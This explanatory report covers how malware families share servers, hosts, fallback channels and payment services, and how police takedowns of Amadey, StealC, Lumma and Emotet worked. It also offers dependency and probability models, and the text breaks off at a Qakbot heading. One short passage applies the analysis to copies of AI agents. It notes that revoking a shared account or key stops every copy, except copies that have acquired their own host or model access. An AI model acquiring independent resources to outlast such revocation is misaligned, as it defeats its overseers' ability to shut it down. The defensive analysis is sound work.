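# Shared infrastructure and the joint takedown of malware families, with lessons for copies of AI agents

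## What malware families share and why they can fall together

Malware is software that people use to spy on, damage or take over other people's computers. Security researchers sort it into families. The programs in a family share code, and usually the same people run or sell all of them. A takedown is an action by police, courts or companies to stop a malware operation. The largest recent takedowns in Europe are part of Operation Endgame, a campaign that the European police agency Europol and the judicial agency Eurojust support. Its rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026 each hit several families together.

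Malware families can go down together when they have a shared dependency, which is a server, host, account, supplier or payment service that two or more of them need in order to work. The loss of several families through one event is a joint loss. Families can also go down at about the same time because police acted against each one separately. News reports of the two cases look much alike, but a single seizure can disable several families only if they have a shared dependency.

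### From infection to payment

A botnet is a network of infected computers under the control of the same operator. The computers fetch instructions and updates from command servers. Some operators use the botnet for their own thefts. Others sell access to the infected computers to other criminals, which *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) calls a pay-per-install service.

That trade relies on loaders, malware used mainly to install other malware, often for paying customers. Amadey, a typical loader, has been on sale since 2018. According to the security company ESET, which tracked Amadey for three years, a newly infected computer sends a short signal to its command server, which replies with a waiting time, such as ten minutes. The computer then sends its operating system, user name and antivirus product, and receives a list of tasks. A common task is to download and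 run a particular program.

That program is often someone else's product. It may be StealC, an infostealer that collects saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to a command server. According to Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026), the data stolen from one computer often sells for 10 to 50 dollars. Brokers test the logins and resell the ones that work, some of them to ransomware gangs.

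Criminals pay one another at nearly every step. An Amadey licence costs 600 dollars in Bitcoin, and StealC rents for 300 dollars a month. Licence holders can also sell installations on the machines they infect. The largest Amadey botnet that ESET found delivered an average of about 14 programs to each victim at once. Many victims received several copies of the same infostealer, each belonging to a different customer of its makers, so ESET infers that the botnet's operators were probably selling installations. One main suspect in the 2024 round of Endgame had earned at least 69 million euros in cryptocurrency by renting out infrastructure for ransomware, according to Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024).

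### Code, command servers, hosting and payment

Malware in the same family shares code, but that does little to make its botnets fall together. Each installed program has its own copy of the code and keeps running even if its author is arrested, though it still needs a server to respond to it. Amadey's sellers give each customer a control panel to install on the customer's own server. When ESET grouped Amadey samples by the addresses and encryption keys inside them, it found 53 separate clusters, in effect 53 botnets built from one program. ESET also saw no Amadey server hand out tasks under more than one key at a time, and the key probably identifies the customer. Seizing one customer's server therefore doesn't disrupt other customers' botnets, even though the malware on the infected machines is nearly identical.

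Common code does create some indirect ties between customers' botnets. One is dependence on the sellers. The malware contains its server's address, so a customer who moves to a new server needs a new build, and Amadey's sellers compile each one themselves for 50 dollars. If police arrested the sellers, the existing botnets would keep running, but customers would find it harder to move them. StealC customers depend less on the sellers because they can generate as many builds as they like. Customers can also be exposed by the same flaw. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft and Allies Smash Shared Infrastructure of Amadey and StealC Malware* reports that researchers found a flaw in StealC's control panel and used it to gather data for a takedown in June 2026. One such flaw can give access to many customers' panels, but somebody still has to find and enter each one.

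A shared command server links botnets much more closely. If two botnets get their orders from the same server and have no backup, disconnecting it cuts off both at once. Lumma Stealer, another infostealer, came close to this arrangement, because its operators ran one server network for all their paying customers. But the network's domain names kept changing. ESET counted 3,353 of them between June 2024 and May 2025, with about 74 new ones a week, according to National Law Review's *ESET takes part in global operation to disrupt Lumma Stealer*.

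Defenders can seize a command server or have its hosting company switch it off. If the malware finds its server through a domain name, they can also take control of the name and point it at a sinkhole, a server run by defenders. Infected computers then connect to the sinkhole instead of the criminals' server, and defenders can use those connections to identify which machines need cleaning. Britain's National Crime Agency used a sinkhole against the banking malware Dridex in 2015. If the malware contains a numerical address instead of a domain name, defenders usually need the cooperation of the company that hosts the server or carries its traffic. In the June 2026 action against Amadey and StealC, ESET counted around 50 domains and nearly 200 numerical addresses, so much of that work required more than changing domain records.

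Many operators prepare for the loss of their main servers by setting up a fallback channel, a second route for regaining control. The simplest is a spare address, and an Amadey sample can hold up to three. Lumma's operators also used the messaging service Telegram, where infected computers could look up a current address. So the loss of a shared server brings down the botnets that use it together only when they have no other working route, or when defenders close the other routes at the same time.

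Malware families with different authors and different command servers can still rent those servers from the same hosting company. Bulletproof hosting is sold to criminals by providers that ignore complaints. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance that the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners in six countries, adds that these providers knowingly market to criminals and do not cooperate in good faith with court orders. Cutting off such a provider can take unrelated customers offline, as happened with the American host McColo in 2008. This has become harder since. CISA warns that bulletproof providers increasingly resell capacity leased or stolen from legitimate companies, and that they can obtain a new network number within two to five business days and move their address ranges to it.

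Of the four ties, payment takes the longest to affect the malware when it is cut. If an exchange freezes the wallet that receives payments for a loader, every infected computer will still accept commands the next morning. But the seller cannot collect or spend the proceeds, and may stop paying for servers and updates. In the June 2026 action, the authorities restricted more than 41 million euros in criminal cryptocurrency, according to The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ networks*, but that figure does not show how many botnets stopped.

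### Three ways to fall together

Malware families can fall together because they lose the same component or their supplier, or because police happen to strike them in the same week. The June 2026 action is a good test of this distinction because press reports did not separate the three causes.

Microsoft presented the joint takedown as the loss of a component that both families shared. It filed a single civil case covering both in a federal court in Florida on 10 June, and the court issued a temporary restraining order the next day, according to the court file on Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) page. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) explains that different criminals had developed the two tools but that both "relied on the same infrastructure". This allowed the lawyers to treat them as one conspiracy under RICO, an American law against organised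 crime. The operation disrupted more than 200 command servers.

ESET took part in the same operation but found no infrastructure common to Amadey's customers and none common to StealC's. The StealC customers' servers fell into 73 separate clusters. ESET says StealC is hard to disrupt because it has no weak point. Microsoft's technical account also cites an attack chain that the security firm Trellix reported in December 2025, in which Amadey delivered StealC and StealC then connected to separate command servers.

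The two accounts can both be true. ESET compared Amadey customers with each other and StealC customers with each other, whereas Microsoft's claim is about the link between the families. A criminal who pays for both tools may well keep both control panels on one machine or with one hosting provider. There would then be dozens of small shared dependencies, each linking one customer's Amadey botnet to the same customer's StealC operation, but no single server whose loss would stop either family. The scale of the takedown also suggests this, since defenders would not have needed to go after 200 servers if they could have removed one common server. A court can join two families in one conspiracy because of such links, but that does not make their servers depend on each other. Lumma's centrally run network is a better example of a common component.

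When a loader shuts down, its customers' malware stops arriving on new machines, but the copies already installed keep their own command servers and go on working. Upatre existed only to deliver other malware, and researchers regarded its deliveries as key to the operation of Dyre, a banking trojan. Emotet, by contrast, served several distinct criminal groups. Krebs on Security (2021) reported when police seized its servers that January that these groups had used it to install their own programs, above all the Ryuk ransomware and the banking trojan Trickbot. Krebs also warned that machines with those programs might need rebuilding from scratch, since quarantining Emotet would not remove them.

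Police rely on this pattern when they choose targets. In May 2025 they went after a group of loaders and similar tools. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* explains that these programs stand at the start of the attack chain, so disrupting them damages the whole trade that depends on them. The reasoning is sound, but the extent of the damage depends on how easily customers can find another supplier. StealC, for example, also reaches its victims through pirated software and through loaders other than Amadey. Good measurements of the damage are also scarce. Ife and colleagues had download records from 12 million users for the year in which Russian police arrested Dyre's operators, but they found almost no Dyre downloads in them and had to track Upatre alone.

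In the remaining pattern, the families have only the date of the takedown in common. In November 2026, police in nine countries acted in one week against Gootloader (a loader), CastleRAT (a tool for controlling computers remotely) and StealC. The figures in Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) suggest that these were three separate takedowns. Gootloader lost 14 servers, CastleRAT 120 and StealC 102, a sum of 236, while the reported total is 235. The domains, 218 for Gootloader and 39 for CastleRAT, add up exactly to the reported 257. If the totals cover only these three families and count each server once, at most one server was shared by two of them, and the difference of one may just be a counting error.

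This happened to some extent in June 2026 as well. The action week described in Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* covered Amadey and StealC as well as SocGholish, which spread through fake browser updates on hacked websites, and the official total of 326 servers and 142 domains combines all three families. Microsoft's court case covered only Amadey and StealC. But ITPro's *‘This operation marked a shift in strategy’* said in its headline that RICO had brought down three networks, and it attributed to all three an infection count of 140,000 computers that Microsoft had given for two. A reader of that article would reasonably conclude that SocGholish ran on the same servers as the other two.

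Police can still gain by striking several malware families on the same date, because a customer whose loader has just disappeared will find it harder to replace if several rivals have gone in the same week. The 2024 round of Endgame hit IcedID, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee and Trickbot at once. Some of the suspects had earlier helped to operate Emotet, so these families had people in common as well as a takedown date. But the benefit of striking together comes from removing alternatives, and police need a separate seizure for each family.

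### The same question for copies of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. An AI copy is a running instance of such an agent started from the files, prompt or model weights of another instance. A copy may also use the same cloud account, rented host or model access key as its predecessor. The company that issued a shared account or key might then stop every copy that depends on it by revoking it once. Identical files would not by themselves have that effect, just as identical code does not make 53 Amadey botnets fall with one server. The effect of a revocation depends on which of these resources the copies share, and on whether any copy has already acquired its own account, host or source of model access.

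## Mapping shared dependencies and calculating what would fall

Planners of a joint takedown need to know what each malware family depends on, and what it could use instead, before they choose what to remove. They should list operators separately if all they have in common is that they bought the same program. Each entry therefore covers one lineage, a series of versions in which each new version keeps code, accounts or servers from an earlier one. A single customer's Amadey botnet can count as a lineage, and so can all of Lumma, which has one server network.

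### A table of dependencies

The table below covers five invented families, each run by a single group.

| Family | Main command server | Fallback channel | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Server 1, at Host X | None | Exchange P |
| B | Server 1, at Host X | Server 2, at Host Y | Exchange P |
| C | Server 3, at Host X | None | Exchange P |
| D | Server 4, at Host Y | Messaging account that gives a new address | Exchange P |
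| E | Server 5, at Host Y | None | Exchange P |

For each family, the planner lists every route by which infected computers can get orders and the components each route needs. Removing any one component breaks the route, but the family stops only when it has no working route left. The planner then looks for the smallest set of components whose removal breaks every route, which computer scientists call the hitting set problem. A person can solve it by hand for five families, but hundreds of servers require a program, which may find only a set that is close to the smallest.

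Host X carries the main servers of families A, B and C, but removing it would stop only A and C, because B would switch to Server 2. Families B, D and E use Host Y, but removing that host alone would stop only E, because B would still have Server 1 and D's infected computers would find a new address through the messaging account. So the number of families that use a component can be a poor guide to how many would stop without it.

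Removing both hosts would stop every family except D, and closing the messaging account would stop D as well. Fewer than three removals would not stop every family, because A's server, E's server and D's messaging account share no components. A planner who left out the fallback column would have thought two removals were enough.

The smallest set may be the wrong choice if, for example, Host Y is an ordinary company with thousands of lawful customers. Police would then ask it to switch off only Servers 2, 4 and 5, which raises the total to five removals. If Host X also had to stay up, they would need six.

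Exchange P is the most widely shared entry in the table, but it is not part of any route, so it does not belong in the set.

### Finding the entries

Malware operators do not publish their dependencies, so researchers infer them from traces. Ife and colleagues used download records collected by the security company Symantec. Each of their 81.5 million records lists a downloaded file, the web address and server it came from, and the program that fetched it. They took one day's records from each week of a year and turned them into graphs whose points are files, web addresses, domain names and IP addresses. A line joins two points that belong to the same download. If a program came from one server and then fetched another program, the graph shows the whole chain.

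To follow a family, the researchers picked out its files in each weekly graph and collected everything that had delivered them, such as hosting services, hacked websites and other malware. They also collected the files that the family's programs had installed, which may belong to paying customers. A takedown planner could compare two families in such a graph and look for a server that delivered both.

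Two families can share a point in the graph without sharing a weakness. Some Dridex files came from big file-sharing services such as Dropbox. If another family also stored its files there, the two would appear connected, but Dropbox could delete either family's files without affecting the other's. Counting points can also make a family look more spread out than it is. Ife and colleagues found 139 domains delivering Upatre on one day in April 2016, all clustered around the same set of numerical addresses. Shutting down the machines at those addresses might have been simpler than seizing 139 domains.

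The method also has gaps that matter for a dependency table. It covers only the delivery of malware, and the servers that deliver a program may differ from those that later send it commands. It also tracks each family as a whole, without separating its operators, so it would merge the 53 Amadey botnets that ESET told apart. Upatre downloads fell after the arrest of Dyre's operators, which suggests a link, but Ife and colleagues could not tell from their records what infrastructure the two operations might have shared.

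Download records are even less useful for finding fallback channels, because infected computers may not use those channels until the main servers fail. In *Beheading Hydras*, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) addressed this by simulating the failure. Their system, rza, recommends how to take down a botnet based on what its malware does when it can't reach its main servers.

rza starts with domain names that investigators already connect with the botnet and looks them up in a passive DNS database, which records the numerical addresses each name has pointed to over time. It collects the addresses from the previous seven days, and then all the other names that pointed to them in the same period. An operator who switches to a new name may well keep the old server, because names cost less than addresses. rza drops addresses that reveal nothing about the operator, such as known sinkholes,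 and any name that belongs to one of the 10,000 most visited websites.

The system then runs samples of the botnet's malware under controlled conditions. In some runs, rza answers every domain lookup with a message that the domain does not exist. In others, it interrupts connections to IP addresses. It performs both tests twice, the second time for twice as long, and compares the results with a normal run. Malware that contacts nothing new probably has no fallback. If it tries extra addresses, but no more in the longer run than in the shorter one, it probably has a fixed list of backups. If it tries many more in the longer run, it is either generating new domain names by a formula or searching for other infected computers that can pass on orders.

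These rules classified 97 per cent of 595 test samples correctly. But the researchers had used the same samples to design the rules, so accuracy on unfamiliar malware may be lower.

What rza recommends depends on the fallback:

- If there is none, defenders can seize or block the botnet's domains straight away.
- If there is a fixed list of spares, rza adds them to the starting list and repeats the process until it finds nothing new.
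- If the malware generates domain names, analysts must first work out the formula and secure the cooperation of the registries that administer those names. The Conficker worm generated 50,000 names a day, and a working group had to register all of them in advance.
- If infected computers can pass orders among themselves, defenders must first disrupt that network.

The 2011 takedown of the spam botnet Kelihos shows why the last step matters. Lookups of the domains in the court order stopped on the day of the takedown, so by that measure it was largely a success, but new variants of Kelihos soon emerged. Nadji and colleagues analysed 168 samples from before the takedown and found that the malware could fall back on a network of infected computers, which may have helped the botnet return.

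They also applied rza to 45 botnets that the security company Damballa was tracking in April 2013, and concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them through domain names alone. The paper describes all 42 as having no contingency plan, but its table lists 25 with none and 17 with a fixed list of further domains. A takedown of one of those 17 can fail if it misses the further domains.

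The figure of 42 is also a poor guide to current malware, because many of the servers in the June 2026 action against Amadey and StealC had no domain name to seize. Lumma's use of Telegram would pose another problem, because rza excludes very popular websites. It would probably not recommend blocking Telegram, so the planner would have to ask the company to close the account.

A search broad enough to find every server can also pick up many innocent websites. Nadji and colleagues measured this for a 2012 takedown of a botnet built with Zeus, a widely used malware kit. The domains that rza connected to the botnet drew about 14 times as many daily lookups as the domains in the court order. But only about 3 per cent of the connected domains either had a bad reputation or turned up when the researchers tested the malware. The researchers call removing the entire set the "nuclear" option and recommend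 removing only the narrower set where damage to bystanders would be unacceptable.

A takedown that is too narrow can also cause problems, by leaving malicious domains running. Later in 2012, Microsoft took control of all names under 3322.org, a domain whose subdomains many criminals used, and sinkholed those it considered malicious. Domains with known links to malware on the connected servers drew about 14 times as many lookups as the ones Microsoft had sinkholed. Nadji and colleagues thought the names Microsoft did not sinkhole were very likely to be involved in malicious activity, yet those names even received enterprise-level domain name service.

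The same group also looked for the few removals that would do the most damage. In *Connected colors* (2013), Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues used historical DNS records to build a graph of the hosts behind entire criminal networks. They concluded that defenders could take down many of these networks by removing as few as five domain names.

### The probability of a joint loss

A finished table shows which lineages would stop if a component disappeared. To estimate how likely they are to stop together, the planner also needs probabilities. Suppose several lineages, unlike the families in the table, all depend on one host and have no substitute for it. Let s be the chance that this host goes down within a year. Let q be the chance that a given lineage stops in the same year for a reason that affects only that lineage, such as the arrest of its operator.

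With probability s the host goes down, and every lineage falls with it. With probability 1 − s the host stays up, and the given lineage then falls with probability q. Its total chance of falling is therefore

s + (1 − s)q.

For all n lineages to fall while the host is up, each must suffer a private loss. If those losses are independent, the chance of this is q multiplied by itself n times, or qⁿ. The chance of losing all n lineages is therefore

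s + (1 − s)qⁿ.

If the lineages have different private chances of falling, the product of those chances takes the place of qⁿ.

With five lineages, s at 0.2 and q at 0.3, each lineage has a 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 chance of falling. The chance of losing all five is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.202. If the five were independent, each with the same 0.44 chance, the chance of losing them all would be 0.44⁵, or about 0.016. The shared host makes a complete loss about twelve times as likely.

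The average number of losses is 5 × 0.44 = 2.2 whether the five lineages share a host or have nothing in common, because averages add up in the same way whether or not the losses are linked. A shared host makes the losses bunch together, and it also raises the chance of losing none of the five from 0.055 to 0.134. A planner who looked only at the average would miss this difference.

Fallback channels change the result a great deal. Suppose each lineage has its own fallback, with a 0.5 chance of reconnecting after the host goes down. It must also avoid a private loss, so its chance of surviving the year in which the host fails is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Its chance of falling in that year is 0.65. The chance of losing all five becomes

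0.2 × 0.65⁵ + 0.8 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.025.

This calculation assumes that the lineages reconnect independently. If all five use the same messaging service as their fallback, they may reconnect together or not at all. If the chance of success is still 0.5, each lineage is no more likely to fall than before, but the chance of losing all five is 0.102, about four times as high.

| Assumption | Chance of losing a given lineage | Average number lost | Chance of losing none | Chance of losing all five |
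|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | 0.44 | 2.20 | 0.055 | 0.016 |
| Shared host, no fallback | 0.44 | 2.20 | 0.134 | 0.202 |
| Shared host, separate fallbacks | 0.37 | 1.85 | 0.136 | 0.025 |
| Shared host, common fallback | 0.37 | 1.85 | 0.151 | 0.102 |

In these examples, s is the chance that the host goes down in an ordinary year. Once police decide to seize the host, s becomes mainly their chance of success, which might be 0.9. With no fallbacks, the chance of losing all five lineages would then be about 0.90. If each lineage had a separate fallback with a 0.5 chance of working, the chance of losing all five would be about 0.10, and making the seizure certain to succeed would raise it to no more than 0.12. If police instead kept s at 0.9 and cut each lineage's chance of reconnecting to 0.1, it would rise to about 0.63. On these numbers, police would gain far more from closing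 the fallbacks than from making the seizure more certain.

### The same problem in nuclear safety

Reliability engineers have studied joint failures for decades, because nuclear plants depend on spare equipment. If a plant has three pumps where one would do, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, independent failures would disable all three only once in a million cases. But a single design flaw or maintenance mistake can disable every pump, which engineers call a common-cause failure. *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events* (Kelly and Hemphill, 1988), written for the American nuclear regulator, states that such failures dominate the risk of losing a plant's safety systems.

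One of the simplest models uses the beta factor, the share of a unit's failures that come from common causes. In the example without fallbacks, a lineage has a 0.44 chance of falling, of which 0.2 comes from the shared host, so beta is about 0.45. The model does not distinguish between a common cause that disables two units and one that disables them all. Kelly and Hemphill tested it on simulated failures and found that it sometimes overestimated the true probability by several orders of magnitude.

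Engineers can tolerate that error because it leads them to build in more protection than they need, but it is dangerous for someone planning a takedown because it makes the plan look more effective than it is. Police might seize a host believing that five botnets will stop when three of them can reconnect.

The binomial failure rate model more closely matches a takedown in which some lineages have fallbacks. It assumes that occasional shocks hit the whole system, and that each unit then fails independently with probability p. The shared host with separate fallbacks fits this model, with p at 0.65. Atwood, who developed estimates for the model in 1980, found that it underestimated the probability of losing every unit. He therefore added "lethal shocks", which disable all units at once. Losing a shared host is a lethal shock if no lineage has a fallback.

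A takedown model may well need to include both host seizures and administrator arrests. Each operator has a chance to reconnect elsewhere after a host is seized, but arresting an administrator who maintains the servers and fallbacks for all five lineages might leave no operator able to reconnect.

Engineers can also estimate how often components fail together from records of past failures. The alpha factor model, now common in American nuclear safety studies, divides the number of events in which exactly k components failed together by the number of all failure events. If 3 of 100 recorded events disabled exactly two pumps in a group, the alpha factor for two pumps is 0.03. This method requires a long record of failures, and alpha factors have become harder to estimate as joint failures have become rarer in the nuclear industry. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter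 Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, report that the number of common-cause events in the American regulator's database fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Only two events in the later period were complete failures.

Takedown planners have far fewer past cases to count. Ife and colleagues mention a survey of 19 botnet takedowns between 2008 and 2014, and the takedowns differed widely in method and target.

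Ma and colleagues argue that if one digital control system operates several pumps, engineers should include that connection explicitly in their model of the plant rather than rely on a statistical estimate of how often pumps fail together. Similarly, a host known to carry five lineages belongs in the dependency table. Statistical estimates are more useful for connections that nobody has mapped, such as an undiscovered flaw in a control panel that many customers use.

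### What planners can observe and what they have to guess

Investigators can observe much of the dependency table. Malware samples and network traffic show which servers a lineage uses, and simulated failures like those in rza can reveal a fallback channel that infected computers have never used. But a test may end before the malware tries its last fallback, and samples can't reveal a spare server that an operator has rented if its address hasn't yet been sent to the infected computers.

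The probabilities are much less certain. A planner could estimate q from how often similar botnets have disappeared for independent reasons, although download records seldom show why a botnet became inactive. But the chance of losing everything depends little on q when there are no fallbacks. In the five-lineage example, increasing q from 0.1 to 0.5 raises that chance only from 0.200 to 0.225.

The value of s is mostly a judgement about people and institutions. A court may refuse an order, or a hosting company may warn its customer. Defenders can also lose what they have already seized. Nadji and colleagues recount that the operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 computers, temporarily got its domains back by bribing a registrar.

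The chance of reconnecting is also a guess, and the result is much more sensitive to it. With separate fallbacks and s back at 0.2, lowering that chance from 0.75 to 0.25 raises the probability of losing all five lineages from 0.007 to 0.078. Investigators may know that a fallback exists without knowing whether its operator has kept it working. The formula also leaves out how quickly any survivors might grow after the takedown.

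Independence is perhaps the hardest assumption to check. Operators who appear to have separate fallbacks may have hired the same administrator, or several may quit after hearing of one arrest. In the table of probabilities, the chance of losing all five lineages is 0.025 with separate fallbacks and 0.102 with a common one, although each lineage is equally likely to fall either way. A planner therefore couldn't use records of how often single botnets disappear to choose between the two figures.

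## Removing the command servers: Emotet and Qakbot

Emotet and Qakbot were both loaders, and each had one group running its command servers. That made them easier to stop in a single operation than Amadey, whose customers run their own servers. European and North American police took over Emotet's servers in January 2021, and the FBI led a similar operation against Qakbot in August 2023. Both times, the authorities used the botnet's own channels to send infected computers a file that cut them off from the criminals, but both families later returned.

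Several ransomware gangs reached their victims through these two botnets, so the operations also give some idea of what happens to a loader's customers when it is shut down.

### Emotet's three tiers

In 2017, an Emotet infection disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost the district more than $1.4 million. The FBI's investigation led to a filing in federal court in that state, *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (Newman, 2021), in which an FBI agent described how the botnet worked.

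The criminals arranged their servers in three tiers. Tier 1 was mostly hacked web servers whose owners apparently didn't know about the hack. The criminals rented the servers in Tiers 2 and 3. Every infected computer held a list of dozens of Tier 1 addresses and tried them in turn about every fifteen minutes. Tiers 1 and 2 forwarded encrypted messages to Tier 3, which held the control panels. From there the operators could order an infected computer to download a newer version of Emotet or another group's ransomware.

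This meant the criminals could lose Tier 1 servers with little disruption. Someone who examined an infected computer would find dozens of addresses, but most belonged to hacked websites that the criminals could replace. Every infected computer depended on Tier 3, but the malware's list of addresses did not include Tier 3's.

Emotet also consisted of three botnets. Two members of the Dutch police's high-tech crime team told the trade publication Computable that each had its own victims, servers and encryption keys, and that a computer in one could not communicate with the others. A planner would therefore need three rows for Emotet in a dependency table, even though the same organisation ran all three. The Dutch police counted three main servers. Each may have served one botnet, but the police accounts do not confirm that.

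### Getting into the servers

The Dutch police opened their investigation in July 2019, after a warning from the American authorities. They tapped traffic to and from the command servers, while security companies let Emotet infect test machines and studied what it did. Police also exchanged technical findings with Cryptolaemus, a group of researchers who tracked the botnet, after its members signed confidentiality agreements. By April 2020 the investigators understood the infrastructure well.

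The police could also see which companies had Emotet on their networks. A ransomware attack usually came some time after an Emotet infection, so the police could have kept quiet and learned more about the criminals. Instead, they decided to warn the companies as fast as they could, through covert channels that protected the investigation.

In September 2020 the operators moved two of their three main servers from Russia to the Netherlands. A Dutch law in force since 2019 lets police break into computers when they investigate serious crimes, but only on Dutch territory. Before the move, the police could only listen to traffic. Afterwards they entered the servers at night, when the operators were less active. From inside, they watched how the operators started new campaigns and which servers they used.

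The targets' choice of where to put their servers sharply raised the takedown's chance of success. Nobody planning the operation in 2019 could have sensibly quantified that. According to Computable, requests for legal help from other countries often take a long time and do not always succeed, so the police might have waited years for access to the servers if they had been in Russia.

American law raised a different problem, because the plan involved changing software on computers in the United States. A federal rule allows a judge to authorise remote searches of damaged computers if they are in five or more judicial districts. Foreign police would place the file on the Emotet servers, but Newman asked for a warrant "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court regarded the two countries' work as a joint venture. The warrant allowed the authorities to copy Emotet's keys and server lists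 from infected computers and to record routing information, but not to read the owners' communications.

### Sending the update

Dutch and German police built replacement command servers in advance. In the last week of January 2021, they locked Emotet's operators out and placed their own file where infected computers normally collected updates. The file replaced the malware's server list with a list of police servers and changed its encryption keys, so updated computers contacted the police and could no longer process the criminals' orders. The police servers forwarded nothing and recorded each computer's IP address so that the authorities could warn its owner.

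The police could not seize every Tier 1 server. Some were in countries that might not cooperate in time, and some hosting companies might have warned the criminals. So Team Cymru, a company that monitors botnets, asked network operators to block traffic to the servers police could not seize. According to Team Cymru's *Taking Down Emotet*, only one of the operators invited to the planning calls declined, because it would not act without legal papers. Another wanted to help but had stopped making changes to its network during the COVID-19 lockdowns.

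Blocking helped because an infected computer tried another address when one didn't respond. Suppose a computer had a list of 50 working servers, of which police controlled 10, and tried them in random order. Its chance of reaching a police server first would be 10 in 50, or 0.2. If network operators blocked 30 of the other 40, the chance would rise to 10 in 20, or 0.5. If they blocked all 40, the computer could reach only police servers. A computer with no police servers on its list would then reach no server at all, so it would receive no criminal orders while the blocks lasted, but it might also miss the police update.

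Team Cymru saw the number of active Tier 1 servers fall from over 100 to zero on 26 January. Feodotracker, a Swiss tracker, showed a fall only from 98 to 20. Krebs on Security noted at the time that some of those 20 might already be in police hands. That could explain the difference, because Team Cymru checked whether each server still responded as an Emotet server should, and the seized ones did not.

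WeLiveSecurity, ESET's news site, reported a much higher figure from Britain's National Crime Agency of about 700 servers taken offline. It described them as command servers, but their uses included launching new campaigns and making the infrastructure more resilient, so the figure probably covers more than the active Tier 1 servers. Much of the remaining work was sending warnings. According to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the FBI told more than 20 American hosting companies about more than 45 compromised addresses and notified authorities in more than 50 countries about hundreds of others.

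### How many computers the police reached

The number of infected computers depends heavily on what the authorities counted.

| Date or period | Count | Number |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to January 2021 | Computers worldwide that appeared infected at some point | About 1.6 million |
| January 2021 | Those in the United States that appeared to be still infected | Over 45,000 |
| 26 January to 19 February 2021 | Computers in the United States that received the police file | About 2,000 |
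| By 16 April 2021 | Systems redirected to police servers, according to the German police | More than 50,000 |

The first three figures come from Newman's affidavit, and the last comes from a German police statement cited in SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. On these figures, the file had reached roughly 4 per cent of the American computers after more than three weeks. If the German count is worldwide, it is about 3 per cent of the 1.6 million.

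The criminals did not necessarily keep control of the other 97 per cent. The 1.6 million includes every computer that seemed infected at any time over almost ten months, and many owners had probably cleaned or replaced theirs by January. Investigators identified computers by IP address, and a home computer's address can change, so they may have counted some more than once. Other computers may have been switched off or unable to reach a police server. Still, Newman told the court that thousands of American computers known to have had an active infection had not received the file. For those computers, the takedown depended on the seizures and the network blocks.

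### Backups, warnings and removal

Police also looked for anything the criminals could use to rebuild, and found backup files on some of the servers. In a statement that Privacy-Web published in English, the Dutch police said the criminals could have used these files to resume work fairly quickly, and hoped the operation would seriously complicate any rebuilding. A researcher who took part was more confident, and told WIRED that the team had learned how the criminals used their backups and had seized every one, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*.

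Police can be sure only about the backups they found. Brad Haas, of the security company Cofense, thought Emotet's operators very likely had other copies of the stolen data. Accounts of arrests differed. ASIS International reported two in Ukraine, while the Dutch officers told Computable there had been searches there but no arrests yet. Haas wrote that the people ultimately in charge were still at large.

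The authorities warned victims in several ways. The Dutch police had found 600,000 stolen email addresses with passwords, and set up a website where people could check whether theirs was among them. Eurojust and Europol's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) adds that investigators distributed information worldwide through computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with attacks.

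The police left Emotet on the infected computers for three months. Their file contained a removal routine that started on 25 April 2021. Germany's federal police said they needed to identify the affected systems to secure evidence and let the owners clean them fully. Hasherezade and Segura, researchers at the security company Malwarebytes, similarly suggested that administrators might need time to examine their machines and look for other infections.

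The delay was useful because disabled copies of Emotet kept contacting police servers, revealing the addresses of computers that might also contain worse malware. Removing Emotet immediately would have ended this contact.

The uninstall routine could run only on computers that had received the file, so SearchSecurity's report, when the date came, that German police had uninstalled all remaining Emotet infections was too broad. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) put the number of remaining systems at roughly one million, about twenty times the number that the German police reported redirecting. It also noted that the routine did not erase malware that other groups had installed through Emotet, and that it was somewhat unclear whether the routine covered computers in the United States.

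### What happened to Emotet's customers

The takedown stopped all three Emotet botnets but not Trickbot or Qakbot. On the day of the announcement, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that both remained active on computers where Emotet had installed them, and that they often led to ransomware such as Ryuk and Egregor. His warning fits what the police file did, but he didn't say how many infections remained.

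The effect on new infections is harder to judge. Duo's *Authorities Take Down Emotet Botnet* reports that Britain's National Crime Agency credited Emotet with enabling up to 70 per cent of the world's malware. If that were even roughly right, we would expect the loss of such a large supplier to cause a visible fall in Trickbot and Ryuk attacks early in 2021. But the police and court accounts contain no before-and-after count of either, so we can't tell from them whether Emotet's customers suffered or changed suppliers.

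Counting new Trickbot infections by how they arrived would help show whether the Emotet takedown reduced them. If those delivered through Emotet disappeared and the others stayed level, that would be fairly good evidence that it had. If the others rose by the same amount, Trickbot had found a replacement. The total alone would be misleading, because Microsoft and the American military had attacked Trickbot three months before the Emotet takedown, and any fall in early 2021 could have been a delayed effect of that attack.

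The effect on Ryuk would be even harder to measure, because Ryuk often arrived through Trickbot, which might have been on a victim's computer for some time. Ryuk attacks could therefore have continued for weeks after January 2021 without any new deliveries from Emotet.

Qakbot survived the loss of deliveries from Emotet in January 2021, which is some evidence that a malware family can outlast its supplier. In the first half of 2023, the security company ReliaQuest found Qakbot in nearly a third of the loader infections it observed, more than any other loader. Emotet had returned by then, however, so the figure isn't a clean measure of how Qakbot did without it.

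### Taking over Qakbot

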